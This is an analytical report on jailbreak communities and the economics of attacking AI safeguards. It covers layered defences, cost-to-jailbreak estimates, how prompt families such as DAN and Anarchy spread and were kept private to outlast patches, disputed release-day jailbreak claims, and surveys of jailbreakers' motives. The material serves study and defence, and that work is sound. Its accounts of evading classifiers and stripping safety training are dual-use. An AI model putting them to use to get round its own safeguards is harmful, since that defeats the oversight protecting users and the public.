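# What jailbreak communities reveal about the economics of attacking AI safeguards

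## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the costs on each side

Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. Companies that run large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, put several safeguards around each one. People outside the companies look for jailbreaks, and some share what they find on forums, social media and chat servers. The economic question is whether finding a jailbreak takes less time and money than stopping it, and whether that can change.

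Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that attackers have the advantage. A new jailbreak is just a new piece of text, and bloggers can maintain lists of working ones, while a new defence takes research and retraining and often fails against the next kind of attack. They applied a rule from computer security that a defender cannot stay ahead when new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences. To get ahead, the defender has to change that ratio, usually by committing substantial resources up front.

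Some evidence suggests that the ratio can change. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold for certain kinds of harmful request. The institute's testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. Prices also vary widely between companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a jailbreak cost $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest.

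### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour. If a library's chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel, a narrow jailbreak might be a wording that gets it to name the murderer in one detective story but fails for every other book. A universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI calls "a reusable key", works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the library, this would be a wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending for nearly any title the user inserts.

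An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can use it for question after question without searching again. A narrow jailbreak is little help with a complicated task that has dozens of steps to ask about, because the attacker has to start a new search whenever a question falls outside it.

Studies define "most" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical paper behind FAR.AI's estimates, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) requires success on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but it set attackers a harder test, in which they had to get answers to all eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model would give. The strictest definition, in *An Example Safety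 Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), requires a mechanical procedure that turns any question into one the model answers just as it would without safeguards. A wording that gave away 60 of the library's 100 endings would meet the majority definition but not the other two, so a count of universal jailbreaks is hard to interpret without its threshold.

### The layers a request meets

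Clymer and colleagues described a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, which is a good guide to the barriers a request faces. The user first opens an account, and the developer may check their identity, mainly to make it harder for a banned person to return under another name.

The request then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. These rules allow college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

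If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still decline because the developer has trained it to refuse certain kinds of requests. This refusal training is the only layer inside the model.

An output classifier then checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it. Early versions checked only the answer, so attackers learned to make the model write answers that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that checks the question and answer together. In their tests, attackers found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt against it than against separate classifiers, but it cost about 50% more to run. Some companies also monitor the model's intermediate reasoning or internal signals. Other defences rewrite a suspicious request or answer instead of blocking it, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026)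 puts these defences in separate stages.

In the last layer, the company looks for patterns in an account's requests across conversations, over days or weeks. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer first suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a member of staff reviews the record and reports the person to the police. A jailbreak that passes every earlier layer can still fail here, because repeated successful requests may eventually draw attention.

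These safeguards all need upkeep. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates safeguards on the system and on access to it from "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. The main maintenance safeguard is the patch, a change a company makes to a model or its safeguards to stop a known jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that collects jailbreaks from the internet, its own classifiers and paid reports, and uses them to update its models every 24 hours. It would even buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price fell to what a novice might pay, which few real companies are likely to do.

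### What a downloaded model lacks

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the layers above work only when the company runs the model on its own machines. When someone else runs it, the company has no account to ban and does not see the requests, and a classifier screens them only if that person installs one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, adds that the developer cannot trace abuse to its source or recall the model, and that a fix reaches only users who adopt it.

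That leaves refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, for instance by further training that undoes the earlier safety training. Once one person has done this, they can share the altered model with others, who can use it without a jailbreak. Two things limit the damage. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which keeps most amateurs out. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that leaving harmful material out of the original training data appears harder to reverse than refusal training, though the techniques were still immature.

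Open-weight models also make closed ones easier to attack. An attacker can practise on a downloaded model without being monitored or risking a ban, then test whether a similar model hosted by a company has the same weaknesses.

### Who pays for what

The attacker's first cost is finding the jailbreak: hours of trial and error, some skill, and fees for the queries or the computing power.

A jailbreak may also fail several times before it works, and the disguise that gets a request past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, using hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This loss may be disappearing, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it vanishes as models become more capable.

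Attackers also risk getting caught, which for most people means losing an account. Clymer and colleagues proposed measuring that loss in hours of extra work. Their testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned one, the evaluators add to that tester's recorded time the hours a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. The risk of police involvement is harder to convert into hours, and it presumably affects a hobbyist very differently from someone planning an attack.

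A defender pays for researchers, training data and testing before anyone attacks the model. It then pays to run classifiers on all traffic, including harmless requests, for as long as the model is in service. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type added 23% to computing costs.

Safeguards also block some harmless requests, and the users who sent them bear part of the loss. Companies accept some of these false refusals on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak obtains only this probably harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

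Patching a jailbreak can cause even more false refusals. Within days of that release, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to point out software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic judged this a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier works in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, a burden that did not fall on the researchers who found the bypass.

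### Why copying matters

A jailbreak may take days to find but only a second to copy, because it is a piece of text or a short recipe. One person's use of it does not stop anyone else's. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the older classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. If an attacker had posted one of these and a thousand people had used it, the search time would have averaged less than two minutes per person.

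This is why sharing is central to the economics of jailbreaking. A safeguard that makes jailbreaks ten times harder to find gives little protection if one person can find a jailbreak and share it with everybody, but quite a lot if each attacker has to find their own.

But the company can read the forum too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Timm and colleagues took most of their building blocks from public papers, code repositories and online communities. They kept the underlying ideas but reworded nearly all of the building blocks, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wordings in wide circulation. Publishing a jailbreak therefore makes it easier for everyone to obtain but probably shortens the time it works, and whoever discovers it has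 to weigh these two effects. The balance of effort between attackers and developers then depends on how fast a patch arrives and how much rewording it takes to get around the patch.

### Measuring the contest

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it gets answered. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Under Pressure* that the measure's main weakness is that it shows "how often, but not at what cost". In their example, one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both score 100%, though the second took ten times the work to jailbreak.

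Their experiments show the same thing with real systems. Against a small open-weight model with no safety training, three automated attack methods all reached 100% success. Reaching 50% took between about 9 trillion and 59 trillion arithmetic operations per request, depending on the method. Counting operations makes it possible to compare very different attacks, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it, but it leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of a ban.

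Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) showed that some studies give an attack one try per request, while others give it many and keep the best result. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time on a single try would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Studies also differ in which requests they use and in who or what judges whether an answer was harmful.

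The cost to jailbreak addresses the economic question more directly. It is the estimated spending needed to find one universal jailbreak by a stated method. The estimates by Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the research team's software, so they rank models by how hard they are to jailbreak but do not give a market price.

Estimates of other costs have to come from other records. Posts in jailbreak communities show when a prompt appeared, how it spread and which prompts belong to the same prompt family, a cluster of closely similar wordings, but they leave out anything a finder kept private. Surveys and interviews provide evidence about motives, but only from people willing to answer. Red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for weaknesses they report) provide figures for hours and prize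 money, but the participants run none of a criminal's risks. Researchers who retest old jailbreaks can estimate patch lifetime, the time from a patch until a variant of the same jailbreak works again. The companies' own figures are almost the only evidence on running costs and false refusals. Criminal markets show what sellers charge, but not whether the goods work. Economists can use models to calculate when the advantage would shift between attackers and defenders, but they need figures for the costs first.

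## Who shares jailbreaks and how they spread

The fullest record of jailbreak sharing covers the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, which came from at least 803 accounts. Most accounts shared a single prompt, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

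### How the researchers built the record

The prompts came from 14 sources. Three were subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit, and six were servers on Discord, a chat platform where people join groups through an invitation link. The rest were three websites that collect prompts and two existing datasets. To choose the Discord servers, Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest servers it listed, and kept the six that had a channel for collecting prompts.

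| Source | Jailbreak prompts | Accounts sharing them | Prompts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak (Reddit) | 225 | 183 | 1.2 |
| r/ChatGPT (Reddit) | 176 | 147 | 1.2 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius (Reddit) | 24 | 21 | 1.1 |
| Six Discord servers | 469 | 183 | 2.6 |
| FlowGPT (website) | 405 | 254 | 1.6 |
| AIPRM (website) | 25 | 23 | 1.1 |
| JailbreakChat (website) | 79 | unknown | unknown |
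| Two datasets | 2 | unknown | unknown |

The researchers mostly relied on posters to identify jailbreaks. On r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a post qualified if its author had tagged it "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". Every prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat qualified automatically. Software then extracted the prompts that followed each forum's standard format, and two of the researchers checked the results. This method probably missed many jailbreaks. It found only 176 in more than 163,000 posts on r/ChatGPT, and it would have excluded any posted without the tag or the standard format.

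As a further check, three people labelled 400 randomly chosen prompts, half of them supposed jailbreaks. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.925 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score measures their agreement with one another, not with the posters' tags, and they did not have to decide whether a prompt worked.

Many of the 1,405 prompts were slightly altered copies of others. To group them, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Turning "lock" into "clock" takes one. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which left about 4,500 links among nearly a million possible pairs. A standard algorithm then looked for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside, and found 131 prompt families. (Shen and colleagues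 call them "communities", but they are groups of texts, not of people.)

Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140 families, so the count depends little on the choice of algorithm. It depends much more on wording, because a jailbreak translated into Spanish or rewritten from scratch would have counted as a new family even though the idea was the same.

About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while larger families appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

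Shen and colleagues suggest that the large families spread because they worked, but their tests support this only weakly. On the GPT-3.5 model of March 2023, prompts from the 11 largest families got answers to 68.5% of harmful questions on average. A sample of 129 prompts from the other families got answers to 64.4%, and 16 of those prompts got answers to more than 95%. The model answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak at all, so both averages overstate how much the jailbreaks helped. A company that patched only the popular jailbreaks would have missed some obscure ones that worked just as well.

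### A small core and a large fringe

Of the 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharers were amateurs, and note that commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked. The 28 persistent accounts shared an average of nine prompts each. The busiest, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts across three servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

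Account information is missing for 81 of the prompts, which leaves 1,324. As a rough estimate, the one-time sharers supplied about 48% of those, the 28 persistent accounts about 19% (28 × 9 = 252), and the other 143 accounts the remaining third, or about three prompts each.

The 28 core accounts made up 3.5% of all accounts and shared about a fifth of the jailbreaks. If they had all left, roughly four-fifths of the prompts might still have appeared. The loss could have been larger, because some one-time sharers were probably passing on the core's work, but the data show only who posted a text and not who wrote it.

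Forums on any subject normally have many users who post only once or twice. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined posts by 89,346 users of the main ChatGPT subreddit and found an average of 1.53 posts per user. Two posts were enough to put someone in the top 20%, and only 32 users had more than 50. The jailbreak sharers averaged a similar 1.65 prompts each. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts all posts and the other only jailbreaks. The r/ChatGPT dataset is also probably a sample, because it contains fewer posts than Shen and colleagues had collected there by the end of 2023, and sampling makes users look less active than they are. Still, the large number of one-time sharers is little evidence of anything specific to jailbreaking.

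Someone who revises a jailbreak prompt for eight months and adapts it to each new model is maintaining it. People who share a jailbreak only once are unlikely to return and repair it after developers patch it, so a small core of persistent users probably kept old jailbreaks working.

Sharing was most concentrated on Discord. On one server, Spreadsheet Warriors, three accounts supplied all 61 jailbreaks, whereas the 225 on Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts. Discord users also shared slightly more jailbreaks on average (2.6 each) than ordinary prompts (2.2). Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the platform's privacy.

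However, these figures count accounts rather than people, so someone who used different names on Reddit and Discord is counted twice. The accounts in the table add up to 811, only eight more than the total of 803, so the researchers recognised almost nobody in more than one of these places. Few people may have posted in several, but if people often changed names between platforms, the core was smaller and more active than it appears.

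### From forums to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days later. The earliest large family, built around a prompt called DAN (short for "do anything now"), first appeared on January 8, 2023 on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a general prompt-sharing forum where fewer than 4% of the prompts collected were jailbreaks. Variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. The family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

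The delay of about three weeks gave developers who read the forums some time to respond before a jailbreak reached the websites' users.

One family of jailbreak prompts, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", spread far more slowly. It first appeared on Discord on April 3, 2023, and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, so that nobody would detect them. These users seem to have understood that a jailbreak stops working sooner once it is public, and they gave up a wider audience to keep theirs working.

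The last Anarchy prompt in the data dates from September 9, about two and a half weeks after the family reached Reddit. Exposure may have ended its use, but two other large families also stopped appearing within the three weeks before that date, so the timing could be a coincidence.

Anarchy's first months on Discord are in the data only because the researchers had joined the server. They found the servers they studied through a public directory, where a group that wanted real secrecy would not have listed itself. Private sharing was therefore probably more common than this one case suggests, and some of the people most skilled at finding jailbreaks may have shared them this way.

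In the months before September 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the pair as a service on a website, using the forums to advertise it. Two of the newer large jailbreak families appeared only on the website FlowGPT.

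The evidence for this shift is thin, because by then FlowGPT was the only website in the data with new prompts. The newest prompts from JailbreakChat date from May 2023, and the newest from AIPRM date from June. Three of the six Discord servers had also stopped yielding new prompts by the end of September. FlowGPT was clearly attracting jailbreaks, but some Discord users may have moved to servers that the researchers had not joined.

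The tests also hint at what FlowGPT's users wanted. GPT-3.5 readily wrote political campaign emails when the researchers asked for them. When they put a prompt from one of the FlowGPT families before the same request, the model refused, with the reply that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". The prompt's writer presumably wanted sexual role-play, and the prompt was of little use for anything else.

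### What became of the venues

None of the three best-known venues of 2023 survives in its old form. JailbreakChat was the simplest. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could submit a jailbreak, which went up after a brief check, and logged-in users could vote for it if it worked or against it if it didn't. They could change their votes later, so the ranking roughly tracked which prompts had stopped working. The site's maintainer kept it running until 2024, although Shen and colleagues report that updates stopped after May 2023.

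FlowGPT moved towards finished chatbots. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) studied it in *FlowGPT* as a platform where creators build chatbots and share them with other users. The Express Tribune described a marketplace with a recommendation feed and usage counts for each app, and reported that some of the apps were jailbreaks. The company has since turned to role-play. SimilarLabs' *Emochi* lists FlowGPT as the former name of Emochi, an app for chatting with fictional characters. *Emochi AI Review*, by its competitor DreamGen, describes a character library that leans heavily towards sexual content and a subscription that starts at $4.99 a month. Neither source is strong, but both describe an app for chatting with characters. People who once needed a jailbreak for this kind of conversation can now buy it as an ordinary product, which probably removed one reason to share jailbreaks in public.

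The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from 13,500 users in 2023 to more than 229,000 by December 2025, and Reddit then banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that members had no warning and that the ban notice cited only Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to sell data to AI companies.

X was changing its rules at the same time. Its terms effective January 15, 2026 forbid jailbreaking and other prompting meant to override safety controls, and users who break them can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub, a code-sharing site, was taking down repositories, and said the platforms appeared to be coordinating. It offered no evidence beyond the timing. Displaced Reddit users were already filling Discord servers, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single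 company can shut down.

The bans may also have hurt developers, whose staff could no longer follow the subreddit. Fewer people see a prompt on an invitation-only server, so it may work for longer before anyone patches it, as Anarchy's members had hoped.

Discord was already important before the ban. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored several platforms from January to May 2025 and kept 198 prompts after removing near-duplicates. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. The study also monitored X, which is missing from the breakdown. Its sources included neither r/ChatGPTJailbreak nor any prompt-sharing website, so its figures cannot show whether websites had kept the lead they took in late 2023.

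Few of these prompts did well in testing. Gasmi and colleagues altered each one in 71 ways, for example by translating or rephrasing it, and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The models refused outright in 52.9% of cases and gave partial or ambiguous answers in 44.9%.

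More than 2% of shared jailbreaks may work, since some of the alterations may have ruined a good prompt. An attacker also needs only one working version, and the overall rate would still have been about 2% if every prompt had succeeded in just one or two of its 71 versions on each model. Still, the result suggests that a prompt copied from a forum and pasted into a current model will probably fail, so the number of jailbreaks shared is a poor guide to how many are usable.

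### Claims at a model's release

Much of the public attention has moved from forums to a few individuals who announce a jailbreak on X soon after a company releases a model. The best known goes by Pliny the Liberator. VentureBeat credited Pliny with jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and reported that Pliny had founded a Discord community called BASI PROMPT1NG in May 2023 so that jailbreakers could share methods. Latent Space interviewed Pliny and a colleague who goes by John V in December 2025, and the interview also covered a hacker collective called BT6.

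Some jailbreakers work with professional researchers. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a website that the research group had built with Pliny and the BASI community, where thousands of players competed to make models say forbidden words. LMSYS planned to publish the data after a short delay to give developers time to respond. A public leaderboard encourages players to show what they can do, whereas the Anarchy group had every reason to keep quiet.

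Claims of this kind can be hard to check. One example involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny announced on X shortly after the release that the model had been "liberated". Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and published several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

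Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst risks had worked. It added that it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed those safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

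The first of these points is plausible because the product switches from Fable 5 to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a conversation turns to a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology. An answer in a Fable 5 conversation may therefore come from Opus 4.8, though Anthropic did not say whether this had happened here.

The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what its refusal training should prevent, Pliny may well have found one. Anthropic reserves the term for a method that also defeats the classifiers and gives real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both sides could be right by their own definitions. Outsiders cannot settle what the method actually did, because Pliny chose the screenshots and only Anthropic can see its usage records.

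Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how easily someone can use it in an actual attack, and how easy the method is to obtain. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. But if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic is right that Pliny's examples contained only public information, the cybersecurity part would presumably rate 0, however many people saw the post. The scale excludes leaked system prompts because Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself.

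This is a sensible way to separate publicity from danger, but a company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to score them low. Anthropic is developing the draft with industry partners and has asked for outside comments.

The claim spread more widely than the denial. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, stated without qualification that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Readers could easily get confused, because Amazon's researchers had reported their own, narrower bypass of Fable 5 in the same period. 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities, named Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the US export controls that took the model offline from June 12 to July 1, but that account is still disputed.

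0DIN also had evidence that was less public. It keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and was testing them on Fable 5 when the suspension cut the test short. By then 11 had worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The 11 are a minimum because the test was incomplete, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that its catalogue matters. Even so, the figures suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors and that several methods still worked on it, neither of which anyone could have learned from the argument over Pliny's screenshots.

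## Why people jailbreak: surveys, interviews and chat logs

Most people who have told researchers why they jailbreak gave harmless reasons. They were curious, they enjoyed it, or a chatbot had refused something they wanted. Few did it for money. If that is true in general of people who find jailbreaks, most attempts threaten nobody, much of the work is unpaid, and changing the reward may have little effect on how much of it people do.

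### A survey of ordinary users

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) measured how common jailbreaking is among ordinary users. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers invited these regular users to a longer survey and analysed the answers of the 906 who remained after careless or ineligible respondents were removed.

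Grosse and Ebert avoided the word "jailbreak" in their questions, since people may do it without knowing the term. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused. Of these, 231 had tried, about half of them more than once. The paper gives the share as both "a fourth" and 28%, apparently because it divides the 231 by all 906 users in one place and by the 834 who answered the question about refusals in another.

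If people who use chatbots less than once a week had never tried this, the result implies that about 9% of UK adults had done so by mid-2024. About two-thirds of the 351 people who remembered a refusal had tried to get past it.

Jailbreakers gave three main motives in nearly equal numbers. Of the 906 users surveyed, 13.4% had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore its abilities or boundaries, and 13.2% to get specific information. These groups overlap because 103 people chose more than one motive, and each group includes slightly more than half of the jailbreakers.

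Men in the sample were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 men, or 32%, compared with 60 women, or 16%). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots also tried it more often. However, neither gender nor self-rated skill predicted jailbreaking in a statistical model that considered several traits together, so it is unclear what explains the gap.

Grosse and Ebert's broad definition raises the count. They included any attempt to overcome a chatbot's built-in limits, whether or not it worked or the request was harmful. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood and they were "doing nothing wrong", which sounds like a false refusal. Someone who rephrased an innocent medical question would count the same as someone who pasted in a DAN prompt from Reddit. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology"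 may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

The survey also could not identify people who meant harm. Respondents could choose fun, information, exploration or "other", and a person who wanted instructions for a weapon could truthfully have ticked "information".

### What drives the enthusiasts

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who jailbreak as a hobby. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the people who posted most in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), a game designer, an artist and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men; the researchers had approached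 twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to talk.

Most of the 28 people jailbroke in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described losing an hour or two to trial and error in a kind of trance. Alex Albert, who created the website JailbreakChat, told Fortune (2023) that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse was "like you just unlocked that next level" of a video game.

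Many also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his models under control and that a clever opponent could break them immediately.

Unpaid jailbreaking can still bring rewards. Many interviewees mentioned getting credit for adding something useful to the discussion, and one reached 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer. Some already worked in professional red teams, and others hoped to. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." People with that ambition have a financial motive even if nobody pays them for the jailbreak itself.

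Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Attackers later reported much longer times for universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's older classifiers, with an average of 27 hours.

Hobbyists worked quickly partly because they learned from each other. They met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, with no formal organisation, and adapted each other's posts. One compared this to improvised comedy, in which everybody plays with the same idea over and over. The same person thought the active group on Twitter was "at most like a dozen people", which fits the small core of persistent accounts in the forum data. Interviewees were careful to credit others, and some collected examples in blog posts. But most kept no orderly notes, so much of what the community knew was scattered across screenshots.

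The hobbyists' posts were in effect unpaid research for companies as well as attackers. A professional red-teamer told the researchers that their team had started with a framework from academic research, then gone "back to square one" and copied what Twitter users were doing.

These interviews are weak evidence about malice. Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their methods openly, and they defined the activity they were studying as non-malicious. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is newer, but it draws on 22 interviews with AI practitioners, many of whom had published red-teaming research or data, so it is a poor guide to what hobbyists now want.

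### How elaborate ordinary attempts are

Chat logs record what people typed, including things they might not admit to an interviewer. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Nearly half came from LMSYS, whose website lets visitors compare models, and nearly half from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. Two smaller sets came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

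The researchers identified jailbreak attempts with software that scores text for toxicity, meaning rude, sexual, threatening or otherwise offensive language. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a success if the model's side did too. By this rule, about 110,000 conversations (5%) were attempts, and about a third of those succeeded.

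They then compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in a sample of about 104,000 conversations, using twelve measures of complexity. These included length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how easily another language model could predict the text.

The differences were tiny. Creo and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which compares every conversation in one group with every conversation in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's conversation scores higher, minus the share in which the second's does. Zero means no overall difference, and 1 means the first group always scores higher. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, so a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary chat in about 60% of pairs.

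Attempts did not become more elaborate over time either, although only WildChat had dates spanning a long enough period to check. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while defences improve, and that the usual story of an escalating arms race is wrong.

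This conclusion is plausible for the average user but too strong a claim about jailbreaking in general. Toxicity is a poor sign of a jailbreak, because it counts a user who swears at the model as an attacker but probably misses one who asks politely for help with a nerve agent. The study is therefore likely to miss the cleverest attempts, since a good disguise makes a harmful request look ordinary. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for searching chat logs, lists disguised requests and jailbreaks that unfold over several messages among the main difficulties. Text statistics also measure effort badly, because a user can paste a long prompt in a second or spend days finding a short one.

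The 5% figure is also a poor estimate of how often people try, because many visitors to LMSYS came to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English LMSYS conversations and found that adversarial and explicit prompts were concentrated near the start.

The LMSYS conversations date from April to August 2023, when simple tricks often worked, so users had little reason to try elaborate ones. Creo and colleagues also infer a natural limit because none of their measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are unusually common. But other patterns allow extreme cases too, so the test does not establish a limit. A few very skilled jailbreak finders could have kept improving without changing the averages, and because jailbreaks are easy to copy, those few may be enough to supply other users.

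### Whether money changes the supply

If people jailbreak for fun or status, a company cannot expect them to stop when the reward is low, or to produce many more jailbreaks when it is high. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price. If the reward is the price, an elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling it brings in about 20% more jailbreaks.

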